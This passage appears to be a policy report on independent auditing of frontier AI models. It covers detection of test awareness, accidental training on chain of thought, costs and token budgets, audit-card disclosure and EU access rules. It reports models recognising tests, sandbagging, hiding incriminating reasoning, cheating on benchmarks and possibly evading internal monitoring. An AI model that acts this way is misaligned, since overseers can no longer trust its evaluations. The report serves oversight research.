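| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
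| Identifies a single test conversation as a test, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations (chance: 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at recognizing a test, but an auditor who only counted remarks about being tested would have ranked it the least aware. The comparison also required conversations from real use, which the developer usually controls. The institute found no sabotage of safety research in its three days of testing, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated the result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also studied sabotage and test recognition together in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

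Apollo Research received two early versions of Opus 4.6 and saw no egregious misalignment. Unlike the institute, it often saw the model voice awareness of being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments. It agreed with Anthropic that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model.

Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Editing o3's remarks about being tested changed its rate of covert actions, as the previous section described. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites other work in which the effects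 differed in size and even direction between models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, and needs the developer's experiments on the model being audited. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

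The auditor also has to ask how the model was trained. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research warns that training a model on honeypots (scenarios that tempt it to misbehave) or similar examples may make it better at recognising tests. If the developer used the same process to create its training scenarios and its deception test, a low score may mean only that the model has learned what such scenarios look like.

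Auditors also need to know whether the training rewards depended on the chain of thought. If they did, the model may have learned to leave out incriminating reasoning, and an auditor who reads the chain of thought for signs of deception would find fewer of them. The Opus 4.6 system card disclosed an error of this kind affecting less than 0.01 per cent of training episodes. Anthropic later reported a separate error that had exposed the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of episodes, in Opus 4.6 and two other models. Redwood Research thinks the immediate damage is limited, partly because Anthropic's case for safety did not rely much on reading the chain of thought.

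OpenAI recommends studying, throughout training, how models reason about tests and oversight, because this reasoning may later no longer be legible in the chain of thought. An auditor who sees only the finished model may have missed the period when the reasoning was easiest to observe.

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) took some comfort from how openly the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

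The score of one in 200 becomes reasonable evidence of honesty if nothing like the test appeared in training, the rewards didn't depend on the chain of thought, and the model behaves just as well when the developer suppresses its recognition of tests. The auditor can't establish the first two conditions by querying the model.

### Records, staff and internal models

Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of the company itself needs documents such as release checklists, records of concerns that staff escalated, incident reports, internal risk assessments and meeting notes. They also want auditors to see how the company allocates its computing power, because a large amount of unexplained use might be a training run nobody mentioned or a sign that the company doesn't fully know what its teams are doing.

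Incident records can change a conclusion that formal tests support. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know who wrote each document, how, and under what incentives. A release checklist is less reliable if the person who signed it would have missed a bonus by delaying the launch. They suggest interviewing staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, since people outside the safety team may describe the same decision differently. Interviews may also reveal a habit of cutting corners that wouldn't appear in any written policy.

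The audit has to include models that the public can't use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An auditor who examined only public products during that time would have seen an older, less capable model than the one staff were using.

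Internal models also operate under different safeguards, so the auditor needs to see the monitoring as well as the model. METR studied both at four companies and concluded that agents in internal use plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without humans knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR also reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A description of the monitoring would probably not have revealed them.

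### What the developer leaves out

An auditor who sees only what the developer selects can check whether each item is accurate, but not whether the selection is fair. Suppose a developer has run 200 tests, of which ten went badly, and hands over 30 of the good ones. The auditor can repeat all 30 and get the same results. If the auditor instead picks 30 at random from a complete list, there is about an 81 per cent chance that they include at least one of the bad tests.

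The random draw works only if the list is complete, and to check that, the auditor needs information the developer did not select. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing public documents with private ones, accounting for computing power, and giving employees protected ways to report what is missing. They also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That deters open refusals but doesn't help when the auditor doesn't know a document exists.

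A less demanding option is a written attestation, a developer's formal statement that something is true. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during the evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A specific question is useful because someone at the company has to find out the answer, and a false answer is harder to excuse than silence. But Lucas Sato of METR explained that METR redacted the checklist's exact wording, so readers of the public report couldn't judge how specific the questions were.

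A developer can't attest to what it doesn't know. If Anthropic had attested in February 2026 that rewards had depended on Opus 4.6's chain of thought in under 0.01 per cent of episodes, the statement would have been sincere, but the figure would have been too low by a factor of about 800. Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have caught the larger error, which affected 8 per cent of episodes. The chance of missing it would have been roughly 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100 ≈ 0.0002). The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller error, which affected under 0.01 per cent of episodes. An auditor allowed to draw that sample could have corrected the figure rather than repeating it from the attestation.

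Auditors can also ask the company follow-up questions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 relies partly on claims about training incentives and evaluation awareness, so METR asked more than two dozen questions while reviewing it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop one objection and downgrade another. Anthropic also disclosed that a scan of its training environments for bad incentives had failed on 4 per cent of them, though a basic human review of those found nothing more worrying than in the rest. It also said that one sabotage experiment had methodological flaws and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This left METR slightly less concerned about the model's ability but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

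How convincing a company's answers are depends on how much the reader already trusts it. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought during some of its training. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research found OpenAI's reassurances very reasonable if readers assumed that the undisclosed facts were favourable, somewhat weaker if they ignored every claim made without evidence, and not convincing at all if they assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively.

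### Trade secrets and hazardous details

Developers have real reasons to hold information back. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could copy a company's methods for selecting training data, and that test transcripts might contain details about specific pathogens or ways to bypass a safeguard. An auditor who works for several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

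They reply that developers can redact sensitive details that aren't central to the results, and share the most hazardous reports only with evaluators who have strong security. Auditors can examine filters under supervision, with access that expires and a record of what they opened. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a separate "clean team" reads confidential files and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

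METR's review of the sabotage report supports this reply. METR read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It judged that publishing any of them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although part of one passage could have been released with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

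Redaction does more harm when the missing fact is central. Redwood Research wanted to know whether the accidental grading was too slight to have taught OpenAI's models to hide their reasoning. The answer depended on how much reinforcement learning the models had undergone, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research called this the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. Commercial sensitivity is a good reason not to publish such a figure, but a weaker reason to keep it from an auditor bound by confidentiality, who could use it in the analysis and publish only the conclusion.

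## Time, computing power, staff and money

In the sandbagging game, the blue team was allowed to fine-tune the models but ran out of time before fine-tuning them on the exercises that would have exposed Oak. An auditor with deep access to a real model can likewise miss a dangerous ability for lack of time, computing power or staff.

### From design to analysis

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has written step-by-step guidance for outside evaluators on running a test. They first decide what the test is for, choose or write the tasks, and adapt them to the model. They then adjust the prompts and agent software by trial and error, do the main run, and check the logs for faults.

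Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they rely on existing tools, public benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and basic prompting. They assume that staffing stays the same, so a shorter period also means fewer hours of expert work. The table applies their account to an imaginary test of a model's hacking ability. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations.

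| Stage | Four weeks | One week |
|---|---|---|
| Design | New tasks that fit the developer's claim | A public benchmark, which the model may have seen in training |
| Adapting | Agent software built for this model | Software left over from an earlier model |
| Debugging | Trial runs, repairs and more trial runs | Repairs only to faults that stop the test |
| Running | Eight runs of each task | One or two runs |
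| Re-running | Repeats of broken runs, and extra runs where the model came close | None; broken runs count as failures |
| Analysis | People read the transcripts and look for cheating or sandbagging | The auditor reports the score |

An auditor can do some of the test design before the model arrives, but this work can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking benchmark built on unpublished software flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

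Auditors may be tempted to skip debugging because a faulty test still produces a score. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports errors in the test environment in roughly 40 per cent of runs on two agent benchmarks. An auditor who counts those runs as failures will underestimate the model. Faults can also inflate scores. On the original version of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks.

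Analysis mostly takes staff time. If one person needs 15 minutes to read a transcript, 800 transcripts take 200 hours, or five working weeks. A language model can do some of the reading. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) used one to inspect its logs and found agents that had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation period, for example when output probabilities replace repeated sampling. But Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators typically need more time to use additional forms of access, so three days of fine-tuning access may be of little use. Developers have reason to keep evaluations short, because a long one ties up their staff and can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the auditor ends up testing an outdated version.

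### A budget of four billion tokens

Suppose the auditor has 100 hacking tasks, gives the model eight runs at each, and allows 5 million tokens a run:

100 × 8 × 5,000,000 = 4,000,000,000 tokens

An agent uses this many tokens because it re-reads the record of its work at every step. Developers charge much less for text they have already stored, known as cached input. The table uses the prices published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, with an assumed mix of 90 per cent cached input, 8 per cent new input and 2 per cent output tokens.

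| Kind of token | Number | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 3.6 billion | $3,600 | $720 |
| New input | 320 million | $4,000 | $2,560 |
| Output | 80 million | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| Total | 4 billion | $11,600 | $6,480 |
| Total if nothing is cached | 4 billion | $43,200 | $34,560 |

The GPT-6 Astra total with caching includes OpenAI's surcharge for storing new text. The Fable total leaves out any such charge.

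Auditors need time as well as money, because developers set rate limits, which cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute. If every token counts towards the cap, it determines the shortest time in which an auditor can finish.

| Tokens per minute | Time for 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 40 million (OpenAI's top published tier for GPT-6 Astra) | 1.7 hours |
| 4 million (its middle tier) | 17 hours |
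| 2 million | 33 hours |
| 1 million (its lowest tier) | 67 hours |
| 200,000 | 14 days |

Published rate limits apply to released models. For an unreleased model, the developer chooses the auditor's limit. At 200,000 tokens a minute, an auditor with one week could process about 2 billion tokens by running day and night. That would be enough for four runs of each task instead of eight, with no tokens left to repeat them if the first attempt had a bug. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a certain task on each run, the auditor has a 57 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once in eight runs, but only a 34 per cent chance in four.

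Running tasks in parallel doesn't help once the auditor has reached the rate limit. Anthropic, for example, applies its limits to a customer's whole organisation. According to Axios, outside testers often share a single rate-limited connection. If five testers shared 2 million tokens a minute equally, each would need about a week for this test instead of 33 hours.

Some tests also have a minimum length that a higher rate limit can't shorten. In MLE-Bench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions, each attempt runs for 24 hours on a graphics processor. One pass through all 75 takes 1,800 processor-hours, and Hugging Face puts its cost at about $5,500, including the model's tokens.

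### What real evaluations cost

The cost of running an evaluation varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for one run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, but a single task cost between 8 cents and $32 depending on the model and the agent software. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one run through a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Hugging Face estimates that PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

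Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, which works out at $16 per million. At that rate, the imaginary hacking test would cost $64,000, several times the estimate with caching. They ran each combination only once, and Hugging Face estimates that running each one eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

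A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on training can afford such sums, but a university group or a small nonprofit often can't. Hugging Face describes the cost of evaluation as a barrier to holding developers accountable.

Auditors can save some money by repeating tests only as often as needed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved between 57 and 97 per cent of planned runs on public benchmarks without affecting the scores. AISI warns that stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent.

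Another method, which Hugging Face describes, keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of past attempts solved. It cuts the work by a factor of two to three and a half and ranks agents in nearly the same order as the full set does. It is poorly suited to an audit of dangerous abilities because it drops the hardest tasks, where a new and worrying ability would first appear.

### How scores rise with the budget

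AISI and Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for governments and AI developers, gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Around 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The imaginary test, capped at 5 million, would have recorded all of these as failures. The average run at AISI's 50-million limit cost only about $10, so most of the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats.

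A low token cap affects the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens for a one-minute job, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

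This affects how AISI measures progress. It estimates a model's time horizon, here the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best recent models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI still kept the lower cap for its regular estimates, because without it the models succeeded so often that the horizon could not be calculated. The cap is sensible for comparing models, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do, and the 2-hour figure is far below the limit of their ability.

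The effect is much weaker in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. It also let each model submit answers repeatedly within a run. The last column shows the gain from the first submission to the best one. This gain overlaps with the gain from extra tokens, so the two can't be added together.

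| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain from extra tokens (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
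| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

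The gains from repeated submissions need careful interpretation, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. A hacker can tell which of ten exploits worked, but someone with ten answers to a chemistry question may have no safe way to find the correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and only 9 when they didn't.

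Using more tokens does not always improve results, either. Kapoor and Stroebl found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their runs. Better agent software can improve results for less money. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools, Hugging Face compares one agent that scored 28.5 per cent for $2,828 with another that scored 57.6 per cent for $1,686. An auditor may therefore gain more from a week of an engineer's time than from a larger token budget.

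MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no levelling off between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with performance improving by up to 59 per cent over that range. An auditor can't know in advance where a new model will level off, so they have to keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising.

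### When the model fails the test

If the model fails all eight runs at one of the imaginary hacking tasks, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that its true success rate on that task is below about 31 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for rare answers (1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31). This figure applies only to runs of 5 million tokens with that agent software, not to runs of 50 million.

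A finding that a model "cannot" do something should state the budget, the number of attempts and the effort spent on elicitation. If the score was still rising when the test ended, it is a lower bound on the model's ability. An auditor can still draw a useful conclusion from it if the budget exceeds what the feared attacker could spend. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a model succeeds in one run out of 20 and each run costs $60, a success costs $1,200. Plenty of criminals could afford that, even though the success rate is only 5 per cent. The cost also falls as tokens get cheaper, so a finding based on what attackers can afford goes out of date even if the model never changes.

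Readers also need to know the testing budget, such as the number of attempts per task, to compare an auditor's results with the developer's. The Future of Life Institute found that Google reported 10 to 50 attempts per task in some of its hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that OpenAI reported 12 attempts for GPT-5. An auditor with time for two attempts could easily get a lower score from the same model and appear to contradict the developer.

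### Priorities when resources are short

INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, has published advice on evaluating AI when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice. Evaluators should first establish which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and what results would change it. They should then run lightweight tests to see whether any sign justifies going deeper, and state the limitations in their report.

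The first step can save a great deal, because there is no point in paying for a more precise score if the developer will apply the same safeguards whether the model scores 40 or 60 per cent. The lightweight tests are riskier. Some abilities appear only at large budgets, so a test that finds nothing may simply have had too small a budget. These tests are better for deciding where to spend the rest of the budget than for clearing a model. In the imaginary test, one run of each task at 1 million tokens would use 100 million tokens. The remaining 3.9 billion would allow 78 runs of 50 million tokens each, which the auditor could use on the tasks that matter most to the decision.

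Some tests may also not be worth running. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* describes a framework, co-written by the company's chief executive, for judging whether an evaluation justifies its burden on the developer, including computing power, staff effort and disruption to a release.

### Who pays

Developers can pay auditors in kind, with free credits for their models. This is cheap for the developer and removes the auditor's token bill, which appeals to small nonprofits, but it also lets the developer decide how large the test can be. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He thought this led to short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks. Auditors who accept no money or credits face the same pressure, because the developer can decline to invite them back.

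Fees can pay for salaries as well as tokens, and they can grow with the demand for audits. But the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically biased findings in management's favour. An auditor with many clients is less exposed to this pressure than one that depends on a single developer. Auditors who own shares in a developer, or hope to work there later, have a similar conflict even if they charge nothing.

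Philanthropy avoids the commercial tie, provided the donor has no stake in the developer. But Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession. Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that philanthropists give about $1 to AI safety and security research for every $400 spent on advancing AI's capabilities, and almost none of the philanthropic money funds independent testing of hacking abilities.

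Governments can offer steadier funding and hire permanent staff. AISI has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A public institute doesn't need a developer's fees, though its government may want the country's own AI companies to do well. The institute may also have no legal power to demand access. The Paris Peace Forum notes that most governments depend on developers' goodwill even to understand the risks.

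Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the auditors. Auditors working with a single company would rotate after a set period. Of these arrangements, this one makes auditors' income least dependent on any one developer's approval. The fund would still depend on the industry as a whole, and if contributions were voluntary, a company unhappy with its audits could stop paying.

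A single $10 million contribution would pay for about 30 studies at Hugging Face's price of $320,000 each. But only the developer can raise the rate limit on an unreleased model.

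## How many rules and reports state what auditors were given

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, April 2025) found that few rules ask for a statement of the auditor's access and resources, and that few published evaluations provide one.

### The Audit Cards study

An audit card is a structured summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. It resembles the "model cards" that developers publish with their models, and it can form part of an existing report. To decide what belongs on one, Staufer and colleagues read 25 papers on auditing and evaluation and noted which details each paper recommended reporting. They grouped these details into six features, then looked for the features in 21 governance frameworks and 20 evaluation reports. Adding up their published scores gives these totals:

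| Feature | What the card should cover | Papers recommending it (of 25) | Frameworks asking for it (of 21) | Reports with anything on it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 18 | 11 | 12 |
| What | The system, the goal and the type of test | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| How | The method, and how to read the scores | 19 | 13 | 20 |
| Access and resources | Depth of access, documents, computing power, time and money | 12 | 2 | 7 |
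| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid, and conflicts of interest | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Review and communication | Independent review, corrections, a clear summary | 17 | 16 | 18 |

The researchers chose frameworks from major jurisdictions and influential institutions that directly concern model testing. Six are official regulations or the nearest equivalent, from Brazil, China, the EU, Singapore, South Korea and the US. Six are the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other nine include summit declarations, guidance from government institutes, METR's advice on company safety policies, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. A framework scored 1 on a feature if it required or recommended reporting that feature, and 0 if it didn't.

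Only the EU framework and the International AI Safety Report scored 1 for access and resources. The researchers assessed the EU framework by reading the AI Act together with the third draft of its Code of Practice. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review with no legal force. The METR, NIST and Anthropic documents covered the other five features and also called for justifications, assumptions and limitations, so their omission of access doesn't reflect a general lack of interest in reporting.

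The 20 evaluation reports date from October 2023 to February 2025. The researchers scored these reports 0 for no information on a feature, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. Seven reports gave some information on access and resources, and each scored 1, so the average across the 20 was 0.35. The average for integrity was even lower, at 0.15. The three reports that included anything on integrity mostly described the people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the auditors.

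The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies, nonprofits and government for half an hour each. They left two interviews out of the analysis because they were off the record. Of the other eight people, at least four worked for outside evaluators, one for a developer and one for a government. The interviews helped the researchers refine the template and supplemented the counts with opinions. For example, four interviewees thought evaluators would welcome guidance on how long an evaluation should take.

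### Limits of the scores

The study measures whether frameworks require access to be reported, not whether they require developers to give it. A framework that forced developers to hand over their weights, but didn't require anyone to disclose that access, would score 0. So would one that stressed the importance of access without asking for it to be reported. The scores for reports likewise reflect what an auditor disclosed, not how much access it had.

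Thirteen of the 20 reports are developers' own papers and model cards. A developer testing its own model has little reason to describe its access, though readers would still want to know how much time and computing power it used. The seven reports by outside testers are more relevant, and three of them included some information on access: METR's report on OpenAI's o1 and two written jointly by the UK and US government institutes. That rate is slightly higher than the developers' four out of 13, but the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much.

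The researchers chose the 20 reports rather than sampling them at random, and they acknowledge that their selection is not exhaustive. Even in a random sample of 20, finding access information in seven reports would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 15 and 59 per cent.

They also acknowledge that simple scores lose detail. The EU's rules scored 1 on every feature, yet the study's appendix notes that the draft Code did not require a developer's report to disclose conflicts of interest. A rule could likewise score 1 for access while asking for much less than a reader would need.

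Some of the "regulations" were also not binding at the time. Brazil's bill had not become law, South Korea's act would not take effect until January 2026, Singapore's framework was optional, and President Trump's administration had already repealed President Biden's executive order. The figure of two in 21 describes the documents as they stood in spring 2025. The EU finished its Code that July, and the three leading companies have since replaced the policies that the study scored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the newer policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible". Those phrases concern whether outsiders test a model at all, and leave open what the testers receive and what anyone must report about it.

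### Later counts

Later counts suggest that a few leading companies now disclose more, but the counts don't show an improvement across the industry. None of the counts repeats the Audit Cards scoring, so they can't establish a trend.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give anyone special access to their models and roughly how many recipients have it. A company could earn points on both questions without describing what any auditor received.

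The average score in this index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from changes to the questions, because 55 were new, several others had become stricter, and only nine stayed the same. But companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted a report on themselves, compared with seven of 23 in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asks more directly about access. Its survey includes questions on outside testing before release, and it publishes what it learns about the depth and length of access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies, and the Future of Life Institute found some details of access for five of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, has such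 details for four of nine:

| Company | Depth of access | Length of access | Query limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Given | Given | Given |
| Google DeepMind | Given | Given | Given |
| Meta | Given | Not given | Given |
| Anthropic | Given | Not given | Not given |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Z.ai | No outside testing before release | – | – |

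Among the eight companies in both editions, the count fell from five to four. Meta joined the group, while xAI and Z.ai dropped out. All of xAI's details in 2025 came from its survey answers, and in 2026 it didn't return the survey. Z.ai returned it but said it had commissioned no outside testing, so it had no access to describe. The count therefore depends partly on who answers the survey, and someone reading only the companies' published reports might find less.

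The Index is also a poor guide to any particular audit, because it usually records the greatest access a company gave to any tester. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave was between two and three weeks. Its testers included Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and two government institutes, and a reader can't tell which of them had access for that long.

Google DeepMind has become more open about who tests its models. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the company often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. By June, the Index listed Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its outside testers.

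The Institute also looked for independent reviews of developers' own safety evaluations, including how much data the reviewers could see, and found none at any of the nine companies. But the Index covers only one flagship model per company. For Anthropic that was Claude Opus 4.7, so it left out METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which concerned Opus 4.6.

Developers' reports on their own tests leave out related details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological abilities. The three reports were among the most detailed available, but none fully described how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance.

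Test conditions can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picked one right answer per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, required the models to find every right answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, a gap that the easier version did not show.

### A complete access statement

The checklist in Audit Cards covers most of what an access statement needs. The table below applies it to the imaginary hacking test from the previous section. The table also adds a question from STREAM about which safeguards were active and one from the Future of Life Institute's survey about query limits.

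| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint of October 1, 2026; the developer changed the model again before release |
| Safeguards | Helpful-only version with all filters off |
| Permissions | Prompting, prefilling and reading the raw chain of thought |
| Access not given | The developer refused fine-tuning; the auditor did not ask for activations |
| Information | A summary of the developer's own hacking tests, without transcripts |
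| Time | 15 business days, October 5 to 23; the model was offline for two of them |
| Computing power | 4 billion tokens in total, at most 1 million a minute and 5 million a run |
| Staff | Three auditors for 300 hours in total; one of the developer's engineers answered questions |
| Work planned but not done | Runs of 50 million tokens on the 20 longest tasks |
| Terms | Fixed fee from the developer, which reviewed the report and removed one passage about its agent software |
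| Expiry | The results no longer apply if the developer changes the model or its agent software |

The entry for permissions lists actions because authors disagree about what "grey-box" covers. The taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues provides terms for such a list. The next entry separates access the developer refused from access the auditor never requested, since only a refusal reflects on the developer.

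Auditors may be reluctant to list the work they didn't finish, but that list can be the most useful entry for a reader. In the sandbagging game, for example, it would have included hacking exercises, the one area where Oak was hiding its ability.

With the statement, the auditor can also word the finding more exactly. Suppose the model solved none of the 20 longest tasks. The auditor can report that a helpful-only version solved none of them in eight runs of 5 million tokens each, without fine-tuning or larger budgets, instead of writing that the model "cannot carry out long attacks".

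Staufer and colleagues recognise that fuller reporting takes time from auditors who often have little to spare. But most of these entries come straight from the contract or the test logs, so the extra work should be small compared with the evaluation.

Some entries may be confidential. Under STREAM, a detail that a developer withholds because it is sensitive still counts as reported if a third party attests to it, and Reed and colleagues followed this rule. An auditor could similarly confirm that it had read the developer's full test transcripts without publishing anything from them.

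Readers would still have to trust that the statement is accurate, a problem that Staufer and colleagues acknowledge for audit cards in general. If the developer and the auditor both signed it, either could dispute a false entry before publication. Joint signing would protect less against an omission that suited them both.

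## What European Union rules require

Only two frameworks in the Audit Cards study called for a statement of the auditor's access, and one was the EU's. The study used a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The EU has since finished the Code and adopted a binding regulation on access.

The rules now have three layers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model and demand access to it. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out what the Commission can ask for. The Code of Practice, which is voluntary, covers the auditors that developers bring in themselves.

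The strongest access terms apply only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. An auditor hired by a company, such as METR or Apollo Research, can rely only on the Code and its contract with that company, not on Article 92 or the Regulation.

| | Article 92 and the Regulation | The Code, before release | The Code, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | The Commission and its appointed experts | Independent evaluators the developer engages | Independent evaluators the developer selects |
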